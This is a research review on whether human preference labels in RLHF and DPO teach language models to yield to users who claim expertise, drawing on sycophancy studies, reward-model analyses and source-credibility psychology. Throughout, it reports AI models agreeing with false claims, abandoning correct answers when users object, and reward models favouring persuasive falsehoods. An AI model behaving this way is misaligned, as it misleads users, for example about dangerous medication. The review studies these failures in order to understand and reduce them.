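# Whether human preference labels teach models to yield to asserted authority

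## What would it mean for preference labels to teach deference to authority?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Developers turn these models into assistants partly by asking people which of two answers is better and training the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Researchers have suspected for years that people reward agreement in these comparisons, and that assistants learn to agree too readily as a result. A narrower suspicion is that people especially reward answers that give way to a user who claims to be an expert, and that models then learn to give way to anyone who makes such a claim.

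A user might write "I am a cardiologist" and add that ibuprofen is the best painkiller for patients with heart failure. This is false, because ibuprofen and related drugs make the body retain salt and water, which can make heart failure worse. One candidate answer explains this and suggests paracetamol, while another thanks the doctor and drafts a dosing plan. A person, called a rater, reads both answers and picks one. That choice is a preference label, a record of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. The rater is probably not a cardiologist and cannot find out whether the user is one. The user's opening words are therefore asserted authority, a claim of expertise, credentials or rank that the reader cannot check.

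### How a choice between two answers becomes training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1 that was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with scraps of web pages. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts with good answers. Preference optimisation follows, and this is the stage that uses preference labels. Current pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a rater's taste matters less.

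*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard form of the recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs on a larger set of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They acknowledged that this number mostly reflected the preferences of their own labellers and researchers.

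Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. The formula does not include whether an answer is true. If 60 raters in 100 preferred the dosing plan for the supposed cardiologist, the best-fitting lead for that answer would be ln(60/40), or about 0.41, regardless of the danger to the patient. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative in the rater's judgment.

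In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The trained model itself implies a reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x under the trained model and the starting model, and β sets how tightly the two stay together. DPO does not remove a bias in the labels, because it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same choices.

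It matters who judges the answers. Some products collect thumbs up or down from users, so the self-described cardiologist may grade the answer that corrects him. In paid labelling, the rater may or may not have written the prompt. Lambert lists an open question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, which is whether developers should give those two roles to different people to avoid sycophancy. The judge can also be another language model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs roughly a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, and describes human labels as noisy but with little bias and AI labels as consistent but biased. If so, a judge model that gave credentials too much weight would make the same error across thousands of labels, while human raters' errors would vary more.

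### Agreeing, backing down and trusting a source

Excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Usage has since spread, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a fragmented concept that includes agreement with false claims, excessive praise and withheld correction. In the cardiologist's case, sycophancy can simply mean agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction.

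That still combines behaviours that need different tests. A model may agree with a claim that is already in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by adding a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer to factual questions, which cut accuracy by up to 27% in the worst of five assistants. A model may also abandon an answer it has already given once the user objects. In their test of this, the user doubted the answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, without giving a reason or suggesting another answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Giving in here is harder to justify as learning from the user, because the objection contains so little information.

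The model may instead trust a third party whom the user cites. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source note alone produced a flip rate (the share of initially correct answers that change to the suggested wrong answer) of 45–88% in seven of eight models. In some of the models, they then found the pattern of internal activity that went with each cue and removed it. In Qwen3.5, an open model, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42.

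Deference to users and deference to cited sources are not completely separate, though. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) identified 1,000 weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that supported giving in to users in each of two small models, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less to users, but they also gave less weight to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, they found roughly a third of the same weights. A result about deference to cited sources may therefore be evidence about deference to users, but it isn't enough to establish how models treat users.

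This affects which experiments count as evidence about asserted authority. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models follow an endorser's answer more as the endorser's stated expertise rises, whether the endorsement is correct or misleading. A user who writes "I am a cardiologist" differs from such an endorser because the same unverified person supplies both the claim and the credential. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that models may discount first-person credentials because anyone can claim them, while a line such as "A Board-Certified Physician thinks" is closer to how authority is usually presented. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) likewise treats the user's expertise and an external source as separate dimensions of how a prompt presents an opinion.

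Deference means moving an answer towards someone's claim because of who makes it. Unlike "sycophancy", the word is neutral, and deference can be right. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis, which is not sycophancy.

### The links in the chain

Preference labels teach deference to asserted authority only if five conditions hold, any of which could fail on its own.

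1. The prompts that raters see contain credential claims, including some from users who are wrong. Without these, labels can still teach a general taste for agreement, but nothing specific to experts.
2. Raters choose the deferential answer more often when the same message gains a claim of expertise. The size of that change is the credential effect.
3. The reward model learns the difference. It has to give the yielding answer a relatively higher score when the credential is there, and not just favour polite or confident prose.
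4. Optimisation carries the difference from the scores into the answers the model writes.
5. The trained model then defers more to claimed experts than it did before this stage. Pretraining text is full of people deferring to doctors and professors, so a model could arrive with the habit, and preference optimisation could leave it alone or even weaken it.

The credential effect compares two versions of a message, so it does not require raters to favour deference overall. Suppose 30% of raters choose the yielding answer when the ibuprofen claim comes from an ordinary user, and 40% when it comes from a self-described cardiologist. The credential effect is 10 percentage points, yet most raters prefer the correction in both cases. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the yielding answer's reward is lower than the correction's by ln(70/30), about 0.85, for the ordinary user and by ln(60/40), about 0.41,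 for the cardiologist. The reward tilt is the reward for agreeing answers minus the reward for correcting ones, averaged over many prompts where the user is wrong. Here it is negative for both kinds of user. Training on such labels would push the model towards correcting everyone, but less strongly when the user claims to be a doctor. The trained model might defer more to claimed experts than to other users and still defer to them less than it did before training.

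Preference labels could instead teach a model to agree with users in general. If 60% of raters favoured the yielding answer whether or not the user claimed a credential, the model would probably learn to yield to everyone, including the cardiologist. An evaluation that tested only users with credentials would show plenty of deference, and researchers might wrongly attribute it to the users' authority. To distinguish deference to authority from general agreement, an experimenter has to show raters the same message with and without the credential, and test the model on both versions before and after preference optimisation.

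### How much should an unchecked credential count?

A model that ignored every claim of expertise would be a poor assistant to real cardiologists. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and they criticise tests that count any change of answer as sycophancy. They ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion in the user's voice. They measure sycophancy as the extra shift in the model's answer when the opinion comes from the user rather than the third party.

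The fault to look for is unjustified capitulation, which means giving up a well-supported answer without strong enough evidence. The simplest form of Bayes' rule provides a standard for how much someone's assertion should change the odds that a claim is true. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the assertion if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

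Suppose the model initially gives the user's medical claim a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A real expert asserts a claim of this kind with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. For a layperson, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. The model cannot verify whether the user is an expert. If half of all credential claims are genuine, regardless of whether the medical claim is true, the average probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3. The user's assertion then raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. The same assertion from a verified expert would raise them to 9 to 19, or about 32%.

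Both figures justify giving the claim somewhat more credence, but not switching to it, because it is still more likely false than true. The answer should keep the correction, but it might sound a little less certain, or ask whether the user has a particular kind of patient in mind. A model that goes from 5% to 60% because of the credential has multiplied the odds by 28.5, when the evidence supported a factor of 3. Even if everyone who claimed a credential really had one, the factor would be only 9. If one in ten did, it would be about 1.7.

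The result changes when the model is less sure to begin with. The table gives the probability that the claim is true after the user asserts it, for three starting probabilities.

| Probability before | Layperson | Claimed expert, half genuine | Verified expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 to 19) | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 17% (1 to 5) | 23% | 38% | 64% |
| 33% (1 to 2) | 43% | 60% | 82% |

With these ratios, a verified expert's claim should change the model's answer if the model initially gave the claim more than a 10% chance of being true. For someone who merely claims to be an expert, the threshold is 25%. Both figures assume that wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing are equally bad. Where wrongly agreeing could harm a patient, it would be sensible to require better than even odds that the claim is true before agreeing. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight claimed expertise should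 get, because that depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system to play. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates and do not assume that models reason this way.

They also require judging an update by the support available at the time, not by how things turn out. A model that moves from 17% to 64% on a verified expert's word has done nothing wrong, even if the expert turns out to be mistaken. A model that abandons an answer it held at 95% because a stranger merely claims a credential has capitulated, even if the stranger happens to be right. In the bottom row of the table, the credential properly decides the matter. A layperson's word leaves the claim at 43%, while an unchecked "I am a cardiologist" brings it to 60%, so a rater who prefers the answer that yields is rewarding good judgment.

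## Do human raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

Most research on preference labels concerns a general preference for agreement, whoever the user is. The size of that preference is the baseline for judging how much a user's claimed credential could add to it.

### Agreement as one feature among many

The claim that raters reward agreement rests largely on the work of Sharma and colleagues, who suspected that human feedback had helped cause the sycophancy they found in five assistants. To see what raters rewarded, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the choices:

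P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how strongly raters favor the feature when everything else is equal. The formula resembles Bradley-Terry, with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference between two reward scores. The researchers used Bayesian regression, starting from the assumption that each weight was probably near zero and as likely to be negative as positive, then updating this assumption using the data.

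The regression used a short list of features and predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on held-out comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, did about as well, predicting about 72%.

No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, which would take two otherwise equal answers from 50–50 to 56–44. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest features, even when the researchers excluded parts of the data or other features from the regression. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

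In some of these checks, whether an answer was "authoritative" predicted raters' choices better than whether it matched the user's beliefs. "Authoritative" here means written in a confident, commanding way, regardless of whether the user claims any authority. A preference for confident answers could even lead raters to choose a firm correction over a hesitant concession.

The regression is limited evidence of sycophancy for two reasons. First, it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. If agreement and truthfulness each had a weight of 0.24 (equivalent to the 6-point effect), raters would split evenly between a false answer that agreed with a mistaken user and a true one that corrected them. Second, it relies on GPT-4 to identify the more truthful answer. If users are usually right and GPT-4 sometimes misses an error, the regression will attribute part of the raters'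 preference for accuracy to agreement.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for less explicit kinds of agreement. They used GPT-4o to judge whether answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, gave vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing without questioning it. They compared preferred and dispreferred answers to 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, and did the same for 10,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF.

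In the advice datasets, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of dispreferred ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. In HH-RLHF, 5% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 4% of dispreferred ones, and 47% were indirect, compared with 41%. All four differences were statistically significant. But preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's framing. In the advice datasets, 18% of preferred answers and 19% of dispreferred ones accepted it, and in HH-RLHF the rate was 55% for both. Of the three behaviours, accepting a flawed premise is the closest to going along with the cardiologist's claim about ibuprofen. Validation can be what a distressed person needs, so a small preference for it isn't necessarily a fault in the labels. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, contains a language model's judgments rather than people's.

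### Why it matters whether the user is right

A rater who cares only about accuracy will prefer agreement whenever the user is right. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer agrees with the user and the other objects, and that the user is right in 80 of them. This rater will choose agreement 80 times and objection 20 times, a 60-point margin in favour of agreement without any preference for flattery. Only pairs in which the user is wrong can therefore show whether raters prefer agreement for its own sake.

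Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted comparisons by the quality of the user's claim. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website vote between answers that usually come from two different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers. The researchers kept 41,783 cases in which the user made at least one claim, and split each four-way choice into pairs.

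A language model labelled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and rated each answer's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The two answers were rated equally agreeable in the remaining 39.6% of pairs, and in almost 70% of pairs in Community Alignment.

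| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the margin in favour of agreement falls from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral claims, so much of the overall preference comes from cases where agreeing was reasonable. In Community Alignment, the margin is small throughout and slightly negative on invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own messages, by contrast favoured agreement most when their moral claims were invalid.

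The margin also varied with what the user seemed to want. In all three datasets, the margin on valid claims was larger for users who were defensive or wanted validation than for users who invited criticism. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena, +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The margin was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

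These differences make it hard to speak of one human preference for agreement. The datasets vary in who judges, what instructions they follow and what users write about. Factual claims appear in 92% of the HH-RLHF cases but only 59% of those from Community Alignment, which has more moral questions and more of users' claims about themselves. The margin also varies within Community Alignment, though it is small overall. Among annotators in the United States, it was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims about the user's own character or situation. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 375 pairs, or about 125 original choices.

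### Wrongly agreeing and wrongly objecting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Preferred answers had this fault more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers take these small gaps as a sign that the labels give models only a weak incentive to be sycophantic.

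The gaps are small partly because, in most pairs, either both answers had the fault or neither did, so those pairs can't be used to tell how raters judge the fault. The table below excludes them and uses the published percentages to calculate the share of the remaining pairs in which raters chose the faulty answer. It does the same for the opposite fault, strongly challenging a user who is right.

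| Dataset | Pairs where only one answer wrongly agreed | Raters chose that answer | Pairs where only one answer wrongly objected | Raters chose that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 15.2% | 58% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19.7% | 55% | 8.5% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 13.1% | 50% | 2.8% | 39% |

When only one of two answers wrongly agreed with the user, raters in HH-RLHF preferred that answer 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward lead of ln(8.8/6.4), or about 0.32. The lead is about 0.21 in Chatbot Arena and close to zero in Community Alignment. These are the nearest available estimates of the reward tilt that human labels would support. They are rough because the two answers also differ in other ways, so an answer that wrongly agrees may have won because it was clearer or more complete.

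Raters were at least as reluctant to accept an unfounded objection. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers wrongly objected, they chose it just 26% of the time. This is reasonable, since contradicting a user who is right is an error, but a reward model could learn from it to penalise all objections, not just mistaken ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly worry that when a dataset contains many valid claims, rewarding agreement with them may teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward.

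All of these figures depend on a language model's judgment of which answer in each pair was more agreeable, or whether the two were tied. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other models, each found a positive overall margin in all three datasets. However, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54–61% of pairs. Random grading errors would pull the margins towards zero, so the true preference may be stronger than measured. Such errors also make the results for narrow groups of claims less certain than the overall direction.

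### Falsehoods that raters could not look up

Existing datasets contain whatever users happened to write, and it is often debatable whether a user needed correcting. Sharma and colleagues built a cleaner test from 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health myths and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common false beliefs. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment.

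The team sorted the statements into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest included the claim that Georgia produces more peaches than any other US state, when California does.

The researchers made the agreeing answers as persuasive as they could. They instructed a model to write a subtly deceptive paragraph supporting each misconception, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They compared these answers with a bare denial, such as a sentence saying the claim seemed wrong, and with a paragraph that explained the error.

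The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing paragraph above the bare denial for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a full paragraph offers more than a one-line denial, whichever position it takes. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer. At the hardest level, however, the agreeing answer still scored higher for 45% of the misconceptions, or roughly 15 of about 33.

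The human test used only the corrections with explanations. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, giving 1,330 judgments. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, and the researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers concluded that more labels from non-experts might not be enough to remove sycophancy.

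The crowdworkers' mistakes may not come from a preference for agreement, though that conclusion is plausible. A rater who believes that Georgia grows the most peaches will choose the answer that says so, whatever the user thinks. Every prompt in the test contained the user's mistaken belief, and the researchers did not show raters the same two answers to a neutral question, so the test cannot show how much that belief mattered. It measures how well non-experts can tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. That ability also matters for the cardiologist's question, because a rater who knows nothing about heart failure may find a confident dosing plan convincing even if the user never mentions a credential.

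The results at the hardest level need particular care. The researchers warned that some of their misconceptions might be true, and Claude 2 would probably have given any true statement a high probability, which would have placed it among the hardest. Some statements at that level are at least debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, so a rater who agreed with the user on these was not clearly wrong. The comparison was also uneven, since the researchers picked each agreeing answer from thousands of attempts and did not describe any such selection for the corrections. Ordinary assistants rarely produce such carefully chosen falsehoods, although a model that had learned to please raters might.

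### Selecting answers by their reward

A reward model that usually favours true answers can still select many false ones. Researchers can test this with best-of-N selection, in which they generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to agree with the misconceptions, generated up to 4,096 answers to each and used three different judges to select the best.

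The first judge was Claude 2's ordinary reward model. The second was the same model with an extra exchange at the start of the conversation, in which the user asked for a strictly factual assessment and the assistant promised to provide one. The third was an idealised oracle that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

Selection with the ordinary reward model made the answers more truthful. The request for accuracy helped somewhat more, and the oracle did far better than either. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that the ordinary reward model selected still failed to refute the user, compared with about 25% for the oracle. The oracle could fail only when none of the 4,096 answers refuted the claim, so the ordinary reward model failed to select an available truthful answer for about half of the hardest misconceptions.

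The researchers also applied best-of-N selection to an assistant without instructions to flatter, using up to 32 answers per prompt. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- **Feedback:** whether comments on an argument became kinder when the user claimed to like it, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it.
- **Answers:** how far a user's stated belief changed the accuracy of answers to factual questions.
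- **Mimicry:** how often the assistant analysed a famous poem under the wrong poet's name because the user had given that name.

Selecting for higher reward increased sycophancy in feedback but reduced it in answers and mimicry. Adding a request for truthfulness to the reward model's input consistently led it to select less sycophantic answers. The model could evidently recognise sycophancy to some degree, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect this ability.

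Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects on sycophancy. In Claude 2, sycophancy increased in feedback and mimicry during this training. In a second model, trained with a different reward model, it increased in feedback and answers, with no clear trend in mimicry. Only feedback sycophancy rose in both models. In those tests, users say they like something, and there may be no single correct response. This fits the idea that raters reward agreement more readily when they can't point to a factual error, but two training runs are too few to establish it.

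### People rating advice about themselves

Crowdworkers who judge someone else's conversation have little personal reason to enjoy agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on people in the user's position, with 2,405 participants in the United States. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance.

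In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either affirming or critical.

Participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and 0.46 points in the one with real conflicts, or about 9–15% of the average rating for critical replies. In the experiments that compared chatbots' replies directly, people who received affirmation were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions and reported 6–9% more trust. Affirming replies also made participants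 more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

Participants rated the affirming and critical versions of the chatbot as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, and did not seem to notice that the affirming one was taking their side. Someone who gives an affirming reply a thumbs up may sincerely believe it was fair, so asking raters to be honest would probably not remove the preference.

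One reason not to read these ratings as preference labels is that each participant saw only one kind of reply and never had to choose between affirmation and criticism. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gap could arise as much because participants disliked disapproval as because they liked affirmation. In the live chats, affirmation was not always a mistake, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues deliberately asked participants to recall ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, as they explained in a preprint of the same title (2025).

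A rough conversion makes the live-chat result easier to compare with pairwise choices. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the quality ratings. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random participant from the affirming group would give a higher rating than a random one from the critical group about 59% of the time.

### How strong the general preference is

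These studies suggest a modest preference for agreement that varies by setting. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures include cases where the user was right. When only one answer wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose it 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the dataset.

In the misconception test, by contrast, most raters preferred a correction to a persuasive falsehood. Every correction in that test explained the user's mistake in a full paragraph, and many of the falsehoods were easy to recognise. In ordinary datasets, the answer that corrects the user may be curt or poorly written, and the rater may not know that the user is wrong. The preference for agreement may therefore depend more on how good the available correction is and whether the rater can recognise the error than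 on a fixed taste for flattery.

None of these analyses isolates users who claim expertise. Sharma and colleagues described the answers, not the people asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated claims by validity, subject, stakes and the user's openness to criticism, but not by the user's stated qualifications. The work on advice concerned personal problems, where people would rarely mention a professional credential.

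The overall averages could easily hide a large credential effect. Suppose that 2% of the users who need correction mention a credential, and that raters choose the answer that wrongly agrees 70% of the time for these users and 58% of the time for everyone else. This difference of 12 percentage points would raise the overall figure by only about a quarter of a point. An equally large effect in the opposite direction, with raters holding professed experts to a higher standard, would be just as hard to detect.

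## What does research on source credibility predict about raters?

Psychologists have long run experiments on whether people judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. These experiments resemble a test of the credential effect, but their participants respond to the source directly, whereas a rater judges a model's reply to the source. The results can therefore only suggest how raters might behave.

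### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students saw an article on nuclear submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others saw the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy.

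The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main analysis covered 244 readings by 61 students who attended every session. Immediately after reading, opinions moved towards the article more often than away from it, by 23.0 percentage points for trusted sources and 6.6 for distrusted ones. The students scored about the same on a factual quiz for both kinds of source (84% and 82%), so they had taken in the same material but accepted less of it from distrusted sources.

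Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Net change from the start was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, apparently because students no longer connected the content with its source. The gap's disappearance matters little for preference labels because raters usually give them right after reading.

Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion, which is closer to what a rater does. Across the published groups combined, students said yes in 58% of cases when the source was trusted and 42% when it was not. The source's name therefore affected both their opinions and their judgment of the reasoning, and a rater told to judge only the quality of an answer might be influenced in a similar way.

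The experiment compared trusted sources with distrusted ones such as Pravda and had no neutral source. Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources. A user without a credential isn't distrusted the way Pravda was, so adding "I am a cardiologist" to an ordinary message could have a much smaller effect. The gap also varied by topic. It was 36 points for submarines, but the distrusted source did slightly better on the future of cinemas.

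### How large the effect is, and for whom

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, concludes that credible sources generally persuade more, though credibility can be a liability under some conditions. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 datasets from about 4,500 people. Immediately after the message, credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.42 under a statistical model that lets the true effect vary between studies.

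The effect of source credibility depended on people's existing opinions and knowledge of the topic. Kumkale and colleagues separated familiar controversies, such as gun control, from topics nobody could have an opinion on yet, such as a fictitious product. They also estimated how much participants knew about each topic. The last column below shows their results as the chance that a random person who received the message from the credible source was more persuaded than a random person who received it from the less credible one, assuming normally distributed attitudes. If credibility made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

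| Existing attitude | Knowledge of the subject | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of being more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low or moderate | 0.75 | 70% |
| No | High | 0.46 | 63% |
| Yes | Low or moderate | 0.33 | 59% |
| Yes | High | 0.24 | 57% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The top row stands out, and it describes a rater who has never thought about painkillers in heart failure. A rater who already believes ibuprofen is dangerous for these patients belongs lower in the table.

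These figures probably overstate the effect of a typed credential. Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments in which participants saw one source as more credible, and left out two reports in which they did not. Raters may not believe a credential claimed by an anonymous user. If half the raters believed it and the rest ignored it, an effect of 0.75 would fall to roughly 0.38.

*Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions* (Ou and Ho, 2024) analysed 85 studies on a slightly different question, whether people find a piece of information believable. Source credibility, message quality and ease of reading all had large correlations with belief, while knowledge of the topic had no significant correlation. This is consistent with the table, because knowledgeable people can be just as ready to believe things overall while relying less on the source. The correlation with ease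 of reading is a problem for raters, because a language model can write fluently on either side of a question.

### When the source outweighs the argument

Dual-process theories of persuasion hold that people sometimes work through an argument and sometimes rely on a quick cue, such as the speaker's expertise. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes, while Shelly Chaiken called them systematic and heuristic processing. In Chaiken's version, which she and Ledgerwood describe in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, people compare how confident they are with how confident they want to be. A rule such as "experts know best" may make them confident enough with little effort. If it doesn't, they examine the arguments, provided they have the time and knowledge.

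Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

- **Stakes:** the change would come either next year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years.
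- **Expertise:** the recording was supposedly based on a report from either a national commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.
- **Arguments:** the strong version cited data, such as a recovery in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, including a friend of the author who took such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

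The table gives the students' average agreement with the proposal on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |

When the exam was ten years away, an expert source raised agreement by about 0.7 on average, and strong arguments raised it by about 0.3. When the exam was a year away, expertise added only about 0.1 and strong arguments added 1.1. When the stakes were low, students even agreed somewhat more with the commission's anecdotes than with the high-school class's data, though that difference could have been due to chance.

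The students also inferred expertise from the arguments, rating the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The stated source made less difference, with ratings of 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the class. A user who discusses ejection fractions and diuretics may therefore sound like a doctor without claiming to be one.

Other experiments gave similar results with different cues. Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) found that a speaker's likability swayed students only when they did not expect to discuss the topic later. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* found that famous athletes in an advertisement had more influence when readers had little reason to care about the product.

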